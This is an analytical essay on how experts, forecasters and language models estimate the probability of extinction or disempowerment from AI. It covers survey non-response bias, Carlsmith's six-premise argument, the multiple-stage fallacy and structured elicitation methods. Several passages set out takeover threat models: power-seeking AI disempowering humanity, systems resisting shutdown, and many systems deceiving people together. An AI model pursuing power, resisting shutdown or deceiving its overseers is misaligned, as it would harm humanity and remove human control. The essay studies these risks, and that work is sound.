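The 5% is the median answer from ESPAI, the survey that got such different answers from different wordings and formats. AI Impacts, the research group that runs it, wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied, and 1,321 of those answered the most general of the direct questions about extinction or similar disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their mean answer was 16.2% and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high probabilities. A journalist could honestly report either number, but the answers vary too widely for either to describe a consensus.

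AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its *FAQ* on methods, which dates from after the 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025, still lists the 2024 results as "coming soon". Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

Several of the people AI Impacts invited have criticised the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to answer because many were written from the perspective of people who already see AI as an existential threat. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would drive humanity extinct. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face never replied, and speculated that people reply more often if they have few emails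 to answer or are keen to air their opinions. She also objected that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics.

A higher response rate can't make up for leaving a group off the invitation list. AI Impacts expanded its list from two venues to six in 2023, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the two original conferences had much the same opinions as the full sample. This result is weak evidence of how ethics researchers would have answered, because the four added venues publish similar technical work.

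### Who replies

The 85% of invitees who did not reply to ESPAI could matter more. Suppose a survey invites 1,100 researchers, of whom 200 are worried about extinction and 900 are not. If 33% of the worried researchers and 11% of the others reply, 66 of the 165 respondents are worried. The response rate is 15%, as in ESPAI, but 40% of respondents are worried, compared with 18% of invitees.

In general, if $r$ is the worried share of respondents and worried people are $k$ times as likely to reply, the worried share $w$ of the invitees satisfies

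$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

With 40% of respondents worried, the true share depends on $k$ as follows:

| How likely worried people are to reply, compared with others | Worried share of invitees |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 31% |
| Twice | 25% |
| Three times | 18% |

The response rate does not appear in the formula. If 90% of the worried researchers and 30% of the others had replied, the response rate would have been a respectable 41% and the bias the same. A high response rate helps only because it leaves less room for the two groups to differ. To judge the bias in ESPAI, we therefore need to know how large $k$ was.

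Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 589 people who had not replied and 369 who had. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, which fits Mitchell's guess that replies come disproportionately from junior people. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Of the respondents with that many citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, against 58% of all respondents. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply. Respondents who took their first degree there gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 10%, twice the figure for Europe and North America, so a more representative sample might have given slightly higher probabilities.

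Public information doesn't show how worried non-respondents are, so AI Impacts also looked for signs of bias among the people who did reply. Only 10.3% of them had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and that group presumably includes most people who would answer a survey out of concern about extinction. Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought still had a median of 5%, so replies from especially concerned people can't explain the headline figure. However, many respondents choose round numbers, so comparing medians can miss differences between groups.

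People like Dietterich, who open the survey, dislike it and leave, are a different problem, and we can calculate the worst case. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If they had all stayed and given less than 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, the share of respondents giving at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 49%. That is a noticeable drop, but about half the field would still have given disaster a substantial probability.

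Most invitees never opened the survey. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so few of them can have stayed away because of their views on extinction in particular. This is hard to reconcile with researchers who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance being three times as likely to reply as the others. It is consistent with their being 1.5 times as likely, which would reduce their share from 47% to about 37%. AI Impacts, which has an obvious interest in defending its survey, suggests a better test: pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the answers change. If the larger payment raised the response rate from 15% to 40% and the answers stayed the same, there would be much less reason to worry about the people who still hadn't replied.

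### People who study the risks

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment is before 2100. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which is the median answer among AI researchers.

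The two surveys asked slightly different questions. The summit question had a deadline, which should lower the answers. But it didn't mention AI, so nuclear wars and pandemics counted, and it left out ESPAI's condition that the disempowerment be as severe as extinction. Attendees' comments show how differently disempowerment could then be interpreted. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another refused to count any future that human preferences still shaped as disempowerment, even if no humans of today's kind were around. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives even now. ESPAI's wording is also ambiguous, though less so. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction"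 can mislead. Organisers could avoid much of this ambiguity by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately.

But wording probably doesn't explain a fivefold gap. The organisers warned that most of their respondents had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work. A commentator added that people who think AGI is far away seldom become leaders in AI safety, and that people who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. The organisers also published answers only from people who agreed to this, which may have narrowed the sample further.

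One AI safety researcher guessed that the people invited to the summit represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. The researcher also complained of an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people partly for their views, give them essays by prominent members of the group, and then report the poll as what leaders in the field believe. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that the disagreements covered by the poll predated the summit. This is a fair response to the concern that the essays changed the answers, but it doesn't address the complaint that people were invited partly for their views.

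This doesn't mean the attendees are wrong. Volcanologists also thought their subject was worth a career, and a survey about eruptions should still include them. But volcanologists who exaggerate the danger are found out when the eruptions they predict don't happen. People who estimate the risk of extinction get no such correction, so it is much harder to tell whether their higher numbers come from knowing more or from having already been worried.

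### What counts as expertise

Hardly anyone has all the knowledge and skill needed to forecast extinction from AI. Someone who trains language models probably has a good idea of what the next one will be able to do, but may never have studied the arguments about why a capable system would resist being switched off, and may know nothing about how governments behave in a crisis. Safety researchers know those arguments but usually entered the field because they found them convincing. Superforecasters are good at turning scattered evidence into accurate probabilities, at least over short periods.

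Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how well AI experts know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The respondents who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 for the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and safety researchers averaged 1.29. (There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field did the study.)

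Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts better. That would help if other experts are less worried because they don't know those concepts. But the correlation between knowing the concepts and worrying could also arise because worried people read more about AI safety, or because a test of a community's vocabulary partly measures who belongs to it. Similarly, people who know astrology's terms are presumably more likely than average to believe in it. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the other experts about standard machine learning.

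ESPAI found a similar but smaller difference. Respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues say of a similar comparison that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are concerned. Even if thinking explains the whole difference, it would raise researchers' median only from 5% to 9%, well below the safety leaders' 25%.

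The answers in Field's survey are also hard to compare with a probability. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 2% can think that it deserves concern and that colleagues who say 30% are exaggerating. Asking for a number would have distinguished this person from someone who puts the risk at 30% and agrees only that researchers should be concerned.

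For conceptual claims it is even less clear who the experts are. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems will be able to experience the world from a point of view of their own, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. The two groups gave similar forecasts:

| Median probability that such a system exists | AI researchers | US adults |
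|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Knowing how to build AI evidently made little difference to the forecasts. But the public and the researchers seem to have had different ideas about what subjective experience is for. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to work as well as a human therapist or judge, whereas most researchers did not think it necessary for any of the jobs on the list. A member of the public might therefore expect AI to have experiences because they expect AI therapists, while a researcher might expect it for some unrelated reason, so the agreement between the groups' medians adds little support for either forecast. Philosophers or neuroscientists might know more about what experience requires, but they have theories to defend, and no observation has yet settled their disagreements.

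### Asking about worries instead

Some social scientists think that asking AI researchers for probabilities is a mistake. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that ESPAI's questions treat respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how varied and uncertain their views are. In the summer of 2024 the team, at University College London, asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk.

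ESPAI's respondents and UCL's don't necessarily contradict each other. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, and is certain that AI is already spreading falsehoods, may well name misinformation as the greater worry. The other UCL results fit this reading, with 87% of researchers saying that AI's benefits outweigh or roughly equal its risks. In ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

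The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Adding both to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into several categories. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to engineer a pandemic would presumably have counted under malicious use. Extinction was still far from the typical researcher's main worry, but 3.4% is the low end of what the answers support.

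The sample is weaker than ESPAI's. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses, 4.3% of those invited. Their published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The formula for non-response applies here too, but the bias could be in either direction, because people tired of hearing about extinction may be especially keen to write about something else.

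An open question does have one advantage, because it doesn't prompt respondents to think of extinction. In UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team explained that it valued the answers for what they reveal about researchers' perceptions, not as predictions. A funder can't use them to estimate how likely extinction is. Organisers who want both perceptions and probabilities can ask the open question first, so that giving a probability can't influence which concerns respondents report.

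Opinions about policy are no substitute for probabilities either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But a researcher might favour a slowdown because of a 2% risk, or oppose one despite a 30% risk because less careful developers would catch up. In 2023, 35% of ESPAI's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the higher figure in 2026 doesn't prove that researchers have become more cautious.

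### Asking language models

Language models are the easiest respondents to recruit. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked models from 33 developers ESPAI's question about extinction or disempowerment, word for word, querying each model five times at each of its reasoning settings. After exclusions, 241 models remained.

| Respondents | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (2023) | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |
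| 241 language models (2026) | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The standard deviation was 23 percentage points among the researchers and 4.6 among the models. Part of this difference arises because Kauk averaged each model's five answers, which smooths out random variation. Judging by how much the repeated answers varied, single answers would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still about a quarter of the researchers'.

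Nearly all the models answered about 10%, but this is much weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had investigated the risk separately. Developers train the models on much of the same text, which probably includes ESPAI's results and many articles about them, and then adjust them in similar ways. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations. Models trained like this would probably answer about 10% whether the true risk was 1% or 40%, so their agreement is hardly any evidence about the true risk. Someone who has already taken ESPAI into account may be counting it twice by adding the models' answers.

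One can put a rough number on how little the extra models add. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, and all the models are equally accurate, the average of $n$ models is only as good as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent respondents. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about ten. Nobody knows the real correlation for this question, because estimating it would require knowing the true risk. The narrow spread is no help, as models that shared a large error would agree just as closely as models that were all correct.

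The same formula applies to people, including the summit's 59 respondents, who move in the same circles. The researchers in ESPAI disagree far more. This makes their survey look less authoritative than the models' answers, but their disagreement accurately reflects how uncertain the field is.

Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as an average of what people have written. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities. The typical estimate rose from 7% for a model costing $0.03 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) to 13.2% for one costing $16. Models that reasoned for longer kept about the same best guess but raised the top of their 90% range. More capable models may understand the danger better, or they may just remember more of what worried experts have written. But newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although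 one would expect them to show the same trend.

Kauk suggests testing whether the models' answers change when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If a model trained without anyone's probability of extinction still answered 10%, it would be harder to argue that it was repeating ESPAI. But it would still have learned about the danger from people's arguments, along with any mistakes those arguments share.

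## Breaking the claim into steps

Someone who gives extinction from AI a 10% chance has usually gone through an argument with several steps, and a critic would like to know which step to dispute. Decomposition asks for a credence in each one. An organiser splits the claim into premises that together lead to it, and respondents judge each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The product of their answers is the probability that every premise is true. With three premises,

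$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A \text{ and } B),$$

where the bar means "given". The premises don't have to be independent. If there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of a traffic jam if it rains, the chance of both is 15%, however rare jams are on dry days.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the funder Open Philanthropy, is the best-known example. Carlsmith started from the worry that AI systems with the wrong goals might compete with people for power, since power is useful for almost any goal. The argument is about "APS" systems, which outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

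All six premises have 2070 as their deadline:

| Premise | In plain words | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
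| High-impact failures | Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

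Carlsmith's doubts about incentives came mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do the work instead. He gave alignment difficulty only 40% because training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, even though current methods don't directly control a system's goals. He expected smaller incidents to warn people before any trillion-dollar failure, but also expected the less responsible developers to continue and others to follow. A trillion dollars in damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far short of the defeat of all humanity.

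The overall probability is very unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith used low and high figures for the premises, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%. Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains why. The original estimates were 5% for catastrophe overall and 65% for APS systems becoming feasible by 2070. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems become feasible, and so a 92% chance that things will be fine. Carlsmith realised that 92% did not match how it would feel to face a machine that outstripped people in science, strategy and persuasion. Readers who are already certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070 can do the same division to get 8% from the original numbers before changing any other estimate.

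It isn't obvious that expecting to feel afraid later should count as evidence. People with a flying phobia know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, and they are right to ignore this in advance. Carlsmith decided to trust his future self because that self will have seen more of the evidence. But the revision is awkward by his own standards. A coherent forecaster's present credence equals the average of the credences they expect to have later, so they should never think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double. Carlsmith's more than doubled in about a year, and the essay concludes that the 5% may simply have been wrong.

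### Where the disagreement sits

Open Philanthropy invited others to review the argument and give their own credences. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* contains twelve of these reviews. The reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%.

Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, put the same premises to its forecasters. They first answered alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and gave their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reported the medians. Here they are beside some of the reviewers' answers, all in percent:

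| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempower-ment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
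| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Wallace and the software engineer both ended at 2%, but they disagree about nearly every step. A survey that collected only the total would not have shown this. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070 but thinks that misaligned ones would almost certainly do enormous damage. The engineer expects the systems to be built and thinks that people will catch the problems in time. If it became clear that APS systems were feasible, Wallace's 2% should rise to about 20%, while the engineer's would hardly change.

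The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty gives 42%, twice his 21%. For the other three premises combined, they gave 0.5% and he gave 25%. The largest difference is over disempowerment, where Carlsmith's probability is eight times theirs. Someone trying to change the superforecasters' minds would therefore do better to explain why people who had just suffered a trillion dollars of damage would still fail to regain control than to argue that AI will soon be powerful or that aligning it is hard. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a reviewer whose final estimate was 0.5%, thought correction would be relatively easy unless capabilities jumped suddenly or many systems had been deceiving people together for a long time. Kokotajlo expected the world's response to be inadequate.

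Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments were not persuasive and their record on long-term questions is less proven. Carlsmith reasoned that some movement was still required, since anyone who would have become more confident if the superforecasters had given high numbers must become less confident when they give low ones.

### Premises that hindsight would not settle

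Carlsmith says the premises are not precise enough for a prediction market, and people could still dispute some of them even if everybody knew the full history of the century. The clearest case is the premise about catastrophe, because two people could agree on every fact about a world run by AI systems but value different things, and so disagree about whether it was a terrible loss. Aschenbrenner gave this premise 50%, partly because the systems' values might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours. Carlsmith considers the premise substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, which he gave as a further reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40%.

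The probability of disempowerment is therefore worth reporting separately. Multiplying the premises up to that point gives 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, a tenfold difference. The last premise, a judgement that forecasting skill would not improve, widens the difference to 25-fold.

Alignment difficulty is partly conceptual too, because it compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, including systems that nobody builds. Suppose that in 2070 every APS system in use is safe. One historian might conclude that safety was easy, and another that it was very hard but strict laws kept attractive, dangerous designs off the market. "Strong" incentives have no threshold either. Billions of dollars of investment might satisfy one reader, while another might also require that APS systems outcompete every other design. The definition of APS systems was also open to interpretation.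 One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them.

The premise about high-impact failures may be hard to resolve, even though it seems the most measurable. Accountants can add up a trillion dollars of damage, but the damage must also result from problems with the systems' objectives, and investigators may disagree about why a system acted as it did, just as respondents disagreed about role-playing. For the disempowerment premise, people could observe that they had lost power but not that the loss was permanent.

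Rewriting a premise can make it clearer without removing the difficulty. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces the comparison in alignment difficulty with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals. This claim is much easier to understand and presumably deserves a probability above 40%. But "some" could mean a single harmless system, so more of the doubt has to be reflected in the probabilities of the later premises, and Carlsmith's credences can't be reused for the new list.

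### Why the product may be too low

The standard objection is what Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, and prediction markets gave him 75%.

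The 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's mistake was to keep the probability at 50% for the fifth and sixth stages. That was too low, because a candidate who survives the first four is probably much stronger than he had thought. Forecasters know in principle that they should allow for this, but it's hard to imagine being surprised four times and then revise one's whole picture of the world. Carlsmith's failure to anticipate the fear seems to come from the same difficulty.

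An invented example shows how much it can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and there are three premises, each with a 90% chance of being true if control is hard and 10% if it is easy. Knowing nothing else, the forecaster gives each premise 50%, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

$$0.5\times 0.9^3 + 0.5\times 0.1^3 = 36.5\%,$$

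because if the first premise is true, control is probably hard, so the second premise deserves 82% and the third 89%. A forecaster who remembers to adjust, but only moves from 50% to 60%, gets 18%, which is still half the correct answer.

Products also come out low because people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who is 90% sure of each of six premises should give the conclusion 53%, but if they say 70% to avoid sounding overconfident, the product falls to 12%. An author who wants a low product can also keep adding premises.

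Small errors of this kind have a large effect on Carlsmith's estimate. Raising every premise by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives

$$0.75\times 0.90\times 0.50\times 0.75\times 0.50\times 1.00 = 12.7\%,$$

about two and a half times the original. Lowering every premise by ten points gives 1.6%. Ten points is a perfectly ordinary disagreement, or a matter of which round number comes to mind, and it moves the total across an eightfold range.

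A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth of Silver's stages to avoid the contested convention that made up the sixth. In Carlsmith's argument, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, or a system that didn't qualify as APS might seek power. Carlsmith thought these routes might add a percentage point or two. That implies that if at least one premise is false, which has a 95% probability, the chance of a power-seeking catastrophe is only 1% or 2%. The total also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI to gain power.

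Nate Soares, another reviewer, thought the argument should run the other way, with survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he praised the report but called 5% "much too low". He used three steps, with 85% for timelines, 95% for alignment difficulty and 95% for catastrophe after that, which gives 77%. The choice of chain makes a big difference when probabilities are middling. If survival needs six successes and each has an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 74%, but if catastrophe needs six failures at 80% each, it is 26%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the forecaster has to argue about which things are necessary.

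### Checking the product against a direct estimate

In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that refusing to decompose a claim is also dangerous, because it can obscure how many things have to be true. *The multi-stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (Van Gelder, 2016) discusses the opposite of Silver's mistake, an alleged tendency not to multiply probabilities along a chain of independent events. Ten independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, even though each is likely to succeed on its own.

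Yudkowsky's other example was a list of everything that would have to go right for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Jeff Kaufman, who wrote the list, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that the probabilities were conditional, that there was no important alternative route to success, and that a result above a threshold chosen in advance would have led to signing up for cryonics. Kaufman accepted that people find it hard to internalise a string of surprises, and that this is a reason to take such models less seriously, but pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will complete a purchase by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works better than guessing the total.

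This is good evidence for decomposition where people can measure each step. A shop can measure what share of visitors put something in the basket, but nobody has a frequency for disempowerment after a trillion dollars of damage. The evidence against decomposition is one election and one disputed list about cryonics, which is too little to show how often multiplying the probabilities gives too low an answer. Kaufman asked readers for more cases.

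What an organiser can do is ask for the total directly as well, and look at the difference. The superforecasters' survey explicitly asked whether multiplying the premises gave a different answer from estimating the conclusion directly. Their median for the conclusion was 1%, whereas their medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%. This fits the objection, but it isn't proof, because the product of medians needn't equal the median of people's products. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises, and give 10% and 80%, 80% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The medians multiply to 1%, although two of the three have a product of 8%. (Multiplying medians also discards the respondents' uncertainty about each premise.)

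Comparing one person's answers with each other is cleaner. Kokotajlo's credences in the six premises multiply to 44%, but Kokotajlo's overall figure was 65%, and the review raised the multiple-stage problem. If the six credences are right, the remaining 21 points must come from worlds in which some premise is false, and the chance of catastrophe in those worlds would have to be 38%. If that seems too high, Kokotajlo should raise at least one credence or lower the overall figure, though the comparison doesn't show which number is wrong.

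As another check, Carlsmith cut the argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, and Carlsmith rounded both versions to 5%. The shorter version should have come out higher than the longer one's 5.1%, because it no longer requires strong incentives, but the discrepancy is tiny compared with the other uncertainties. The agreement between the two versions is not very reassuring, since Carlsmith admits to being used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Asking a new group to judge only the three would be a better test.

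### What happens when people list the parts

Splitting an outcome into alternative ways it could happen usually raises its estimated probability, whereas splitting it into stages usually lowers it. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers left several major causes off the diagram, the share for "all other problems" should have risen about sixfold to cover them, but it only about doubled because people largely forgot the missing causes. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported a similar effect in 1994. Students put the probability that a death was from natural causes at 58%, but when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

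Kaufman encountered this outside an experiment. The first version of the cryonics list had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for unspecified reasons.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how an AI pessimist can raise the estimated probability of catastrophe by listing many routes to it, just as a sceptic can lower it by listing many stages. If someone believes that each of ten mutually exclusive routes has a 1% chance, the total is 10%. But a respondent who is uncomfortable giving such low estimates and writes 3% for each route gets 30%.

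Organisers could measure the effect by randomly giving half of their respondents the plain question and the other half the list. They could also ask everyone to list ways things might turn out well. That wouldn't reveal the true probability, but readers should be told if someone's answer changes from 30% to 10% after listing the good outcomes.

### Mapping the debate before putting numbers on it

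A single chain can't represent several routes, or a fact that affects several premises at once. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) tries to build a map that can. The map expands a diagram of the main disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, drawing on the literature and conversations with experts. Each node is a hypothesis, and links show which hypotheses bear on which others. The map runs from analogies and general beliefs about AI, through how people might build human-level AI and how fast it might improve, to safety research and the different ways of losing control.

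A sudden jump in AI capabilities would make alignment harder, because researchers would have less time to learn from weaker systems, and would also make it harder to recover if something went wrong. Respondents working through a chain of steps have to remember that these two difficulties are connected when they judge disempowerment. If they use a map instead, the sudden jump is a node linked to both, and software can work out the consequences.

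However, a map needs many more probabilities than a chain. Carlsmith's chain needs six, because it follows only the case in which every premise so far is true. On a map, a yes-or-no hypothesis that depends on five others needs a probability for each of the 32 combinations of their answers. Hardly any expert has 32 opinions about one hypothesis, so the modellers must simplify or fill in most of the numbers themselves. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a later thesis, aims to automate part of the modelling. Forecasters can also build trees from questions that resolve within a few years, so that they can eventually check some of the numbers against outcomes.

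The project's researchers wanted to understand the disagreement before they asked anyone for probabilities. They argued that a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is of little use if respondents define "human-level AI" differently or reject the concept. So they tried a method from anthropology called pile sorting, at first only among themselves. A participant sorts cards with terms from AI safety into groups and explains the choices aloud, adding cards for missing ideas and duplicating any that belong in two places. An interviewer asks why two cards belong together and whether other people would agree. If two experts put "deception" in different piles, they may understand the same question differently, and the organisers can find this out before asking them for probabilities. The researchers had not worked out how to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion.

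## Running a structured group

An organiser can also let respondents learn from each other before they give a final answer. One expert may know of an experiment that the others don't know about, and another may have misread the question. But people may copy whoever is most senior or sounds most certain. Structured methods are designed to share information while preventing this copying.

### Delphi and IDEA

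Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. The experts never meet. Each privately sends a facilitator an answer and the reasons for it. The facilitator then shows everyone the median, the spread and the reasons, without names, and asks people whose answers are far from the middle to explain them. Everyone may then revise their answer, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing or the planned number of rounds is complete.

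In an early trial of the Delphi method, RAND's Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the final ones from 167 to 360. Nobody knows whether the right answer lies in that range, so the trial shows that Delphi can produce agreement but not that the agreement is accurate.

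In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Mark Burgman and colleagues in Australia developed in the 2010s, experts talk to each other but don't have to reach a consensus. Each expert first investigates the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best estimate. The group then discusses the anonymous results with a facilitator, who asks what could justify a very high or very low answer and clears up differences in how people read the question. Each expert then privately estimates again, and the organiser aggregates the second answers, usually by averaging them.

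Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a leading AI developer will lose control of a copy of one of its models by 2030:

| Expert | First estimate | Second estimate | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | – |
| B | 5% | 5% | – |
| C | 10% | 8% | Heard from B about a new security measure |
| D | 20% | 12% | Heard from B about a new security measure |
| E | 60% | 15% | Had counted copies stolen by human thieves |
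| Average | 19.4% | 8.4% | |

Nine of the eleven points by which the average falls come from E, who learned what the question meant but nothing new about AI. D lowered their estimate after learning something about security, but the numbers would be the same if D had done so only because 20% looked high beside the other answers. Organisers should therefore keep the written reasons as well as the estimates.

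### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Delphi and IDEA normally count everyone equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each seed question, an expert gives a median and a 90% range. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, and the true answer should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The expert's weight is proportional to

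$$\text{calibration}\times\text{information}.$$

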